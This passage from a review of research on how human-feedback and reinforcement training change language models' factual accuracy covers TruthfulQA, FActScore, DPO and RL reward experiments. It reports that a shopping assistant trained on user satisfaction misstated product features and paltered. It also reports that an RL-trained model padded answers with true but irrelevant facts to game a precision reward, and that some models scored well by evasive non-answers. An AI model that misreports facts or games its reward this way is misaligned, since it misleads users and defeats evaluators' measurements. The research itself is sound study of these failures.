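| InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
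| **Prompt that urges caution** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Feedback, no pretraining text | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The plain prompt contains a few sample questions and answers. The cautious prompt adds an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

With the plain prompt, the supervised fine-tuned model gave far fewer untruthful answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the reduction came from giving evasive, uninformative answers instead. The models trained on feedback gave many more true answers than the supervised model, fewer false ones and almost no evasive ones. This is what we would expect if pretraining had already taught the model both common myths and their corrections, and feedback taught it which to state.

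With the cautious prompt, however, InstructGPT gave untruthful answers to 39% of the questions and the SFT model to only 15%, mostly because the SFT model declined to answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's feedback training seems to have made it less accurate here. The version without that text did better on both prompts, and the difference was large at the smallest size. With the plain prompt, the small feedback-trained model was truthful and informative on 52% of questions without the pretraining text and 29% with it, compared with 19% for GPT-3 of the same size. On truthfulness alone, small InstructGPT was slightly behind GPT-3 (29.7% against 31.2%), which matches the exception in the results section. The extra web text may have reintroduced the misconceptions that the test covers, though this is a guess.

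Ouyang and colleagues also saw failures that neither measure captures well. They suspected that telling contractors to reward humility had taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories it attributed to "some experts".

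### Anthropic's assistant and GPT-4

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models of up to 52 billion parameters trained at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and, at each turn, picked the more "helpful and honest" of two replies, largely deciding for themselves what that meant. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty because they expected other methods to work better for it than human feedback alone.

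Before reinforcement learning, their models went through only context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had a certain prompt in front of it. They were not fine-tuned to imitate human-written answers, so comparing them with the plain language model comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback than comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3.

Feedback training improved TruthfulQA scores for large models, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, so the models could not have gained by declining to answer. On six of seven general tests of language and knowledge, the larger models also scored higher with feedback training than without it. The exception was TriviaQA, which asks for facts such as names and places. This fits the argument that feedback teaches a model few new facts, because the training helped the larger models reject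 popular falsehoods but not recall trivia. Smaller models got worse across a wide range of tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar split. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. RLHF barely changed accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, where the average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, but it worsened calibration. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but this is weak evidence about feedback training because the two models' pretraining also differed.

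### What a TruthfulQA gain is worth

These gains are evidence that general preference training can make models more truthful, but TruthfulQA is a favourable test. Its questions concern myths, which an educated rater can often recognise without looking anything up. Raters' approval should therefore match correctness more often on these questions than on a date in an obscure person's biography.

Caution alone can also produce a high truthfulness score. The large SFT model scored 85% with the cautious prompt. Ranked only by truthfulness, it would beat InstructGPT with the plain prompt and every other model in the table except one.

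Later results have the additional problem of leaked questions. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and UltraFeedback, a popular 2023 collection of AI-judged comparisons, took some of its prompts directly from the benchmark, so a model trained on the full collection has trained on some of the test questions. Leakage into the pretraining data affects the model both before and after feedback training, although feedback might still make a memorised answer easier to bring out. Leakage into the feedback data distorts the comparison more, because it raises only the score after feedback. The InstructGPT results are less exposed to leakage because GPT-3 came out a year before the benchmark.

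### When raters cannot see the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which an assistant can win a user's approval without being truthful. The assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. It sees some or all of their features, while the shopper sees only the prices. Feedback training rewarded the assistant for the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

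The team then tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after this training. In a third of the 3,600 test scenarios, the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. In another third it lacked the feature, and in the rest the assistant had no information on whether the product had it.

| Assistant's information | Said the product had the feature: before | After | Reported its information correctly: before | After |
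|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Across all the scenarios, the share of correct reports fell from 71% to 44%. The assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature before training, and 39% afterwards. But accuracy rose in the scenarios where the product did have the feature, so a test using only those scenarios would have shown an improvement.

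The model seems to have still represented the facts after feedback training but stopped reporting them. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, then measured how closely its claims followed those beliefs. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute correlation between beliefs and claims, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Feedback training raised the index by 0.285. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, but the result suggests that training reduced honesty as well as truthfulness.

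Users were nevertheless more satisfied after training, when more than 80% of responses received the top rating. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value users got from their choices. But the estimated harm from paltering, or using true statements to mislead, nearly doubled after training. A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time would pass most paltering, so measured factual precision could rise despite this problem.

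Liang and colleagues also tested 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant and found much smaller effects. Unverified claims rose by about 9% and paltering by about 8%, compared with 56% and 58% in the shopping scenarios. An AI judge did the labelling, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. The results on product features are more reliable, because the judge only had to check whether the assistant had claimed a feature.

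The training went wrong because the shopper could not see the features. A shopper in that position accepts a false claim about them as readily as a true one, and prefers good news to bad news or an admission of ignorance. The Reddit raters, unlike the shopper, had the original post to check against.

### What before-and-after comparisons establish

In these studies, training on human preferences made some models more truthful and others less. It produced a large gain on common misconceptions even when raters put helpfulness first. But the same kind of training made the shopping assistant misreport facts it had been given, so developers cannot rely on human approval to make models accurate.

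Comparing a model before and after feedback training can show that something in the training changed the accuracy of its answers, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the change, because the training changes several things at once. Feedback-trained models may write longer answers, hedge more or decline less, and each of these can change an accuracy score even if no rater recognised a true or false claim. InstructGPT's extra pretraining text is another possible cause.

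These results may not hold for models of other sizes. Bai and colleagues found that preference training made small models worse where it made larger ones better, and they warned that studying only small models could mislead. The shopping experiment used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and even GPT-4 is now several generations old. The harm found in the shopping experiment could be smaller in a current model, or larger if the model is better at predicting what pleases people.

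The difference between the Reddit raters and the shoppers suggests that preference training improves accuracy when evaluators can check the answers. But the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and rewards, so they cannot establish that checking caused the difference. Testing that requires an experiment that starts with the same model and prompts and varies only the basis on which evaluators rank the answers.

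## Preference training on answers ranked by factual accuracy

Tian and colleagues ranked one set of answers in two ways and trained a copy of the same model on each ranking. One ranking was based on Wikipedia and the other on how consistently a model answered questions about the same facts. No person judged the training answers, and answers did not rank higher for being helpful or pleasant to read.

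### How the ranking worked

The prompts asked for short biographies of 355 well-known people and for answers to questions about 200 common medical conditions. The team kept 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. For biographies, training had five steps:

1. Llama-1 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, wrote ten biographies of each of the 296 training people.
2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims.
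3. A checker scored every claim, and the biography's score was the average over its claims.
4. The team compared all 45 possible pairs of biographies for each person. The higher-scoring biography became the preferred answer, and ties dropped out.
5. The model went through SFT on all the sampled biographies, good and bad, and then DPO on the pairs.

This gives up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels. Min and colleagues paid about $2,000 to have people check 505 biographies, so checking all 2,960 training biographies at that rate would have cost nearly $12,000.

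For the Wikipedia ranking, a fine-tuned Llama model checked whether the person's article supported each claim, as in the automatic version of FActScore. The finished model doesn't use Wikipedia when it answers.

For the consistency ranking, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. A program grouped the matching answers, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group. This score measures how consistently Llama-1 answers the question, not whether the answers match the biography. If a biography called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers were "the cello", the false claim would get a perfect score. The ranking therefore favours biographies that stick to subjects on which Llama-1 gives consistent answers.

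### More true claims or fewer false ones

The two rankings changed Llama-2 7B in different ways:

| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Precision | Medical answers: correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 64% |
| DPO, Wikipedia ranking | 17.06 | 2.00 | 90% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78% |
| DPO, consistency ranking | 11.31 | 2.06 | 85% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70% |

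Training on the Wikipedia ranking added almost five correct claims to the average biography and removed about three wrong ones. Training on the consistency ranking also removed about three wrong claims, but it removed nearly one correct claim too, so most of that improvement came from making fewer claims.

The extra correct claims are surprising because feedback should add little knowledge and the ranking rewarded only the share of claims that were correct. The test people were famous, so the training data probably included most of the relevant facts, and the model only had to produce them more reliably. The writing also became plainer, which may have fit more claims into the same space. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2.

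Some of those claims are of little use to a reader. The Wikipedia-trained Llama-1 wrote a biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig that names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice. It also lists a Best Actress Oscar nomination for *Lady Bird*, but she was nominated for directing and writing it. Other biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

The same kind of checker supplied the training rankings and the main test scores, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the errors in Llama-1's answers. By the human count, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. FActScore measured about the same gain on biographies in this check. On medical questions it measured a gain of 27 points, compared with 18 by the human count, so it overstated that improvement by about half. The people used the same Wikipedia articles as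 the checker, so they could catch the checker's mistakes in applying the articles but not errors in the articles themselves.

Training on the Wikipedia ranking also reduced errors in Llama-2-Chat, the version of Llama-2 that Meta had already trained with RLHF. Wrong claims per biography fell from 6.41 to 4.06, and correct claims rose slightly, from 19.03 to 19.94. On medical questions, wrong claims fell only from 5.50 to 5.25.

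### Asking the model to check itself

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to get a better ranking from the model's own knowledge. They asked the model whether each claim was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. This avoids the flautist problem because the question is about the claim itself.

The model was overconfident at first, so the researchers trained it to judge its own answers to about 82,000 questions, using the known correct answers. It then got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.67, which is still poor. The method needs no reference text when it ranks biographies, but this earlier training requires reference answers.

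The pretrained Llama-2 7B averaged 8.84 correct and 12.65 wrong claims per biography. After training on its own judgments, it averaged 12.12 correct and 14.44 wrong. Its FActScore rose from 40.5% to 46.5%, but the average biography contained almost two more wrong claims. The gain was clearer on TruthfulQA, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 39% to 53%, according to a fine-tuned GPT-3 model that was not used in the training.

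Zhang and colleagues also reran the consistency ranking and got 12.64 correct and 16.16 wrong claims, so the ranking added errors instead of removing them. They suggest that the result differed because they used far fewer training prompts. They also started from a pretrained model with example biographies in its prompt instead of an SFT model. Consistency seems to be a usable but fragile signal, since even in the original experiments the ranking slightly raised the number of wrong medical claims for Llama-1, from 6.31 to 6.88.

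### Accurate answers that taught a model to make things up

Wikipedia can also be used to write the preferred answers, as well as to rank them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon and Meta, tested this in a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, in which one model was trained to prefer what another wrote after reading Wikipedia. The training data covered 500 people and the test data 183, with a wide range of nationalities, professions and levels of fame.

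| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, reading retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Then DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Then DPO preferring retrieval-assisted biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

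Training the model with DPO to prefer retrieval-assisted biographies, which were the most accurate in the study, produced the least accurate model. Its biographies averaged 11 more wrong claims than before DPO, and slightly fewer correct ones. By contrast, training on rankings of the model's own biographies raised FActScore by almost four points.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved passages contained facts the model had not learned, so training pushed it to state things it could not know. Schulman made the same argument about imitation. The pairs were also flawed because all the preferred answers came from one source and all the rejected ones from another, so DPO could teach the model any trait typical of retrieval-assisted writing. If that writing was full of specific dates and titles, the model would learn to supply them without the passages that had made them correct.

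In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it supports the explanation more directly for the pilot's SFT rows than for its DPO rows. In the pilot, the drop from SFT was small (37.9 to 35.7). The collapse came with DPO, which also made the model's own, more familiar way of answering less likely.

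In feedback training, then, it matters both that the preferred answer is accurate and that the model could have written it from what it has learned. Sampling the preferred and rejected answers from the model being trained largely ensures the second condition, and developers of online methods still use DPO on such pairs as a baseline.

### Ranking for helpfulness and accuracy

Requests for biographies are unusual because accuracy is almost all that matters. Lin and colleagues next trained Llama-2 70B to follow all kinds of instructions, which allowed the most direct comparison available between ranking answers for helpfulness and ranking them for accuracy.

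The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. For the helpfulness ranking, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions and scored them itself for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. DPO then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Feedback from human raters might have given different results.

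For the accuracy ranking, the SFT model identified the instructions that needed factual answers, and a separate program checked the claims in each answer against Wikipedia passages. The team dropped pairs whose helpfulness scores were far apart.

FLAME, the full method, also changes SFT. It keeps human-written answers for instructions such as "tell me a story about a pig", but for factual questions it uses answers that the pretrained model generated.

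Each cell below gives the FActScore, with the average numbers of correct and wrong claims in brackets. The second test set, FAVA, has 141 mixed questions that require knowledge. The third is the 241 factual questions in AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions.

| Llama-2 70B | Biographies | FAVA | AlpacaEval facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) |
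| Then DPO, helpfulness | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) |
| Then DPO, accuracy | 47.1 (19.8 / 23.9) | 57.9 (20.0 / 15.9) | 48.2 (17.5 / 19.0) |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) |
| Then DPO, both | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) |

Ranking for helpfulness increased the number of both correct and wrong claims on all three sets. Precision fell on biographies and FAVA but rose on the AlpacaEval questions, so ordinary preference training did not always make answers less accurate. The FAVA result depends on how precision is averaged. The model added about seven correct claims per answer and only one wrong one, so precision rises from 45% to 51% if we pool all the claims. It fell under FActScore, which gives short and long answers equal weight.

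Ranking for accuracy did the reverse, removing 3 wrong claims per answer on biographies and about 10 on each of the other sets, while the number of correct claims rose or fell by little more than one. But GPT-4 judged the answers less helpful, preferring them to those of the helpfulness-trained model on only 41% of AlpacaEval instructions. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because helpfulness training used 18,454 pairs and accuracy training only 3,315, but both models started from the same SFT model.

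FLAME combines both rankings. It scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than the ordinary pipeline and was about as helpful, winning 51% of comparisons. Its feedback step, DPO, did not produce the biography gain. It lowered the model's score from 49.5 after SFT to 47.9, adding six correct claims and nine wrong ones. DPO did help on the other two sets. On FAVA it added almost ten correct claims per answer without adding any wrong ones.

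One example suggests that FLAME also adjusts the amount of detail to what the model has learned. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a famous actor.

These results come from an evaluator much like the one used in training. Both split answers into claims and use a small Llama model to check them against Wikipedia. The training checker was also weak. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, the rank correlation with human annotators was 0.34, so it ordered roughly two in three pairs of answers as people did. It is encouraging that training with such a noisy checker removed so many wrong claims, but some of the apparent gain may be specific to this kind of checker. The only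 other test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, scored by word overlap with reference answers. The two overlap measures moved in opposite directions between SFT and DPO, probably because DPO made answers longer.

### Why Llama-2-Chat's scores conflict

Both teams compared Llama-2-Chat with their own SFT models on biographies and got opposite results. Tian and colleagues found Llama-2-Chat more precise (75% vs. 70%), while Lin and colleagues found it much less precise (33% vs. 45%).

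| | Llama-2 7B, famous people | Llama-2 70B, mixed fame |
|---|---|---|
| SFT: correct / wrong | 12.2 / 5.2 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat: correct / wrong | 19.0 / 6.4 | 23.4 / 43.6 |
| Share of the net extra claims that were correct | 85% | 12% |

In both cases, Llama-2-Chat made more claims than the SFT model, including more wrong ones. The cases differ in whether the additional claims were mostly true. A longer biography mostly adds facts when the pretraining data covers the person well, but when the person is obscure, the model runs out of facts and makes up the rest.

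Model size can't explain the conflict, because the larger model's chat version did far worse even though the larger model should have learned more. Greater size probably helps, since the pretrained 70B model scored 53 on the list with mixed levels of fame and the 7B model scored 39.

The fame of the biographies' subjects seems to matter most. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies written by a Llama model, and precision was 70% for the team that used famous people and 38% for the team that used the mixed list. Their versions of the checker may differ, but probably not by enough to account for 32 points. Fame also helps explain why ranking by FActScore gained 19 points for one team and fewer than 4 for the other. Feedback can make a model more reliable about facts it has learned, and it has learned fewer facts about obscure people.

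The SFT baselines differed too. The 7B baseline was trained on short paragraphs written by Llama-1, an older and weaker model, which made the baseline easier to beat. The 70B baseline was trained on general answers written by people, and its biographies were more than twice as long as the 7B baseline's.

Neither comparison shows how RLHF affected Llama-2-Chat, since Meta also trained it on different SFT data. Testing both sizes of Llama-2-Chat on both lists of people would separate the effect of model size from the effect of how famous the people are. Comparing Llama-2-Chat with Meta's own model from just before RLHF would isolate the effect of RLHF.

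### Correcting preference pairs that reward errors

More recent work corrects existing preference pairs. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the answers in a public preference collection as factual or hallucinated. When the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also added pairs by having a model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers.

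Their method, F-DPO, then changes the DPO loss for pairs that differ in accuracy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big]$$

Here Δh is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, and 0 if both have the same label. In ordinary DPO, a pair contributes less and less to training once the preferred answer is well ahead. Subtracting βλ means the factual answer needs a much larger lead before this happens, so the pair influences training for longer. When λ is 0, the loss is ordinary DPO.

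Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven and a lower rate than the starting model in six. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 0.424 to 0.302 with ordinary DPO and to 0.084 with F-DPO. Most of F-DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO on this model came from the larger required lead. Swapping mislabelled pairs without requiring a larger lead reduced the rate only to 0.280.

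GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers, and those below 5 out of 10 counted as hallucinated. In the published examples, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications, and 9 to one that mostly refused. The headline figure is hard to interpret because part of the fall in "hallucination" may be a rise in refusals of harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.017 to 0.030. Of the other six models, four did slightly better on AlpacaEval after training and two did slightly worse.

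Chaduvula and colleagues found that the judge's scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers (0.8). They also tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. Their training raised its score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This is good evidence of a real improvement on common misconceptions, though the improvement is smaller than the fivefold reduction for Qwen3-8B might suggest. They did not count claims, so we can't tell from the results whether the models stated more true things or fewer false ones.

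### When the rejected answer is also correct

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found a different fault in preference pairs. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on text about 265 articles and stories, then used DPO to help it recall that material. In each pair, the preferred answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own, which was factually correct about two-thirds of the time. In those cases the two answers differed only in style, so DPO trained the model to avoid both its own wording and the correct facts.

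Their solution is to reverse the pairs in which both answers are right, so that the model's own wording becomes the preferred one. If a share *p* of the *N* pairs contains a real factual error, each reversed pair gets a weight *w* chosen so that the pushes towards and away from the reference style cancel out:

$$Np-w\,N(1-p)=0,\quad\text{so}\quad w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When *p* is one third, *w* is one half, which leaves the part of the signal that comes from the facts. The effect of style cancels exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

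The team had the model answer QuALITY, a set of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the same texts, from memory. Accuracy rose from 56.2% before DPO to 59.2% at the best point in training, then slipped to 58.0% by the end. Ordinary DPO never rose above 56.5%. DPO corrected only for answer length reached 57.3%, so length was part of the problem. The answers were scored against an answer key, so the model could not have gained by flattering a judge. But the gain is small. The best results from three training runs averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and picking the best point in each run favours the method.

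A second test, AToKE, covers facts that change, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.2%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 73.8%. The same model, gpt-5-mini, labelled the training pairs and scored the test. This overlap matters less than it does for F-DPO, because the scorer only checked whether an answer matched a known reference.

Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the gain came from recalling stored facts rather than learning new ones, since ordinary DPO used the same reference answers and produced no gain. That is plausible but not conclusive, because ordinary DPO could have taught some new facts while suppressing others. Both tests cover facts from the training texts, so the results show better recall of studied material but not greater accuracy on new subjects.

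### Combining several imperfect checkers

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, avoided the style problem by having each model write two very similar summaries of a news article or Reddit post, so that the main difference in a pair was often a single detail. They scored both summaries against the source with two automatic measures that take little compute. One compares the meaning of sentences, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. They kept a pair only if both measures gave the same summary the higher score, which removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, and then ran DPO on the rest.

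They tested the results with measures that had not been used to rank the training pairs. The main one, AlignScore, rates how well the source supports a summary. On news articles, the score for BART, an older model with about 400 million parameters, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models started higher and gained less. Llama-3.2 3B, for example, rose from 86.1 to 88.7. AlignScore and FactCC, another automatic measure of consistency, rose for all four models on both kinds of text. Training on pairs ranked by a single measure was less dependable and sometimes made Llama and DeepSeek models worse, which suggests that requiring the measures to agree filtered out some of each one's mistakes.

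The test is not fully independent. Like one of the training measures, AlignScore estimates whether one text implies another, and Ye and colleagues used it to choose the better of two ways of making pairs. Agreement between the two measures also can't rule out an error that both make.

They also measured ordinary RLHF, based on people's overall preferences, on the Reddit posts. It lowered AlignScore for all three models, by between 1 and 12 points, although FactCC, another automatic measure, rose slightly for one of them. Stiennon and colleagues had found that RLHF raised accuracy on Reddit summaries, but they used closely supervised raters and had people, rather than automatic measures, score the results.

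The more consistent summaries tended to be less informative. When asked to judge overall quality, ChatGPT preferred the SFT model's summaries to those of the accuracy-trained models in seven of eight comparisons, and the RLHF model's in all three. Its reasons were mostly about detail, which the accuracy-trained models had left out because it might be wrong.

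## Reinforcement learning with automatic fact-checking of long answers

The preference experiments used fixed collections of scored answers. Online reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to exploit flaws in the score, so the design of the score matters more.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself make long answers more accurate. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of questions requiring long factual answers, the models' precision was 10 and 13 percentage points lower than that of similar models without reasoning training. The team suspected that this training had rewarded mathematics and code but not factual accuracy, so they tried rewarding accuracy directly.

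### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model wrote 7,000 factual questions in the style of real user requests. About 3,000 went into SFT and 4,000 into reinforcement learning, where the model wrote four answers to each question. Every answer in the right format earned

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W,$$

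and an answer in the wrong format earned −1. Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that the checker found support for. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

The λ term rewards detail, because a model could otherwise raise its precision by saying very little. A model rewarded only for precision and detail could still score well by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article, so the μ term rewards relevance.

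The checker was a faster version of VeriScore. VeriScore works through an answer piece by piece, while the faster version extracts claims from all the sentences at once and runs the searches and checks in parallel. It still needed 32 high-end graphics processors. The original 8B model judged relevance.

Averaged over the six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. As far as the checker could tell, the trained model therefore stated more true things and fewer false ones. SFT raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer, and reinforcement learning then increased both.

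The number of supported claims barely changed on two of the test sets, LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) and FAVA (30.7 to 30.8). It rose most on the hard part of FACTORY, from 7.8 to 20.2, a surprisingly large gain for a small model with no new source of facts. The hard part of FACTORY was also the only test set where a GPT-4o judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not, so some of the added claims may have been easy background that the questions didn't ask for.

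### What happens without the relevance term

The team trained versions of the model using different parts of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
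| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. It would have looked like the best all-round model on claim counts alone. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

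In an early training run, for example, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The arithmetic of the reward explains the padding. Suppose the model adds a claim that has a probability *p* of being supported. The expected value of the precision term goes up if

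$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. A fact that is almost certain to pass therefore nearly always helps, regardless of the question. The +1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, adds to this effect. An answer with a single supported claim scores only 0.5, while one with 30 claims, all supported, scores 0.97. This may be why rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed here, though it often does elsewhere.

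Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The term's weight was 0.1, so beating the original model's answer counted as much as ten points of precision. The main results come from this version, which had no detail term. When the team used all three terms and raised the detail weight to 0.1, the win rate fell below 50% again, so a large enough reward for detail can evidently outweigh the relevance term.

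The relevance term also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of online training over DPO. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO on pairs ranked by precision alone reached 67.8% precision and a 37.8% win rate. Online training for precision alone did somewhat better, with 69.7% precision and a 43.5% win rate. Rewarding relevance as well raised the win rate to 54.4%.

No humans checked these results, because the team estimated it would cost about $4 per answer. The team used different models for training and testing. Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training, while the smaller models that come with the original VeriScore did the final count, and GPT-4o replaced the 8B judge. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one checking model. But both checkers follow the same procedure and search Google, so a model that learned to prefer easily searchable facts would do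 well on both.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped partial credit. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any contradiction. The team, at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon, trained two Qwen3 models on real user requests. Scoring had three steps:

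1. Before training, the team searched Google for up to ten web pages relevant to each request and stored them.
2. For each new answer, a keyword search picked out the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. Qwen3-32B read the passages and the whole answer together and looked for contradictions.

Because the checker does not split answers into claims, it processes two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time. But a false claim passes if none of the passages deals with it. In the stricter final tests, GPT-4.1 models split each answer into claims and counted a claim as correct only if retrieved text supported it.

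The results for Qwen3-8B include three other kinds of feedback. The middle columns give the share of claims that were wrong, and AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO, ranked by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
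| Online, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Online, all-or-nothing | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made answers less accurate, much as ranking for helpfulness lowered precision on biographies in the FLAME experiments. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

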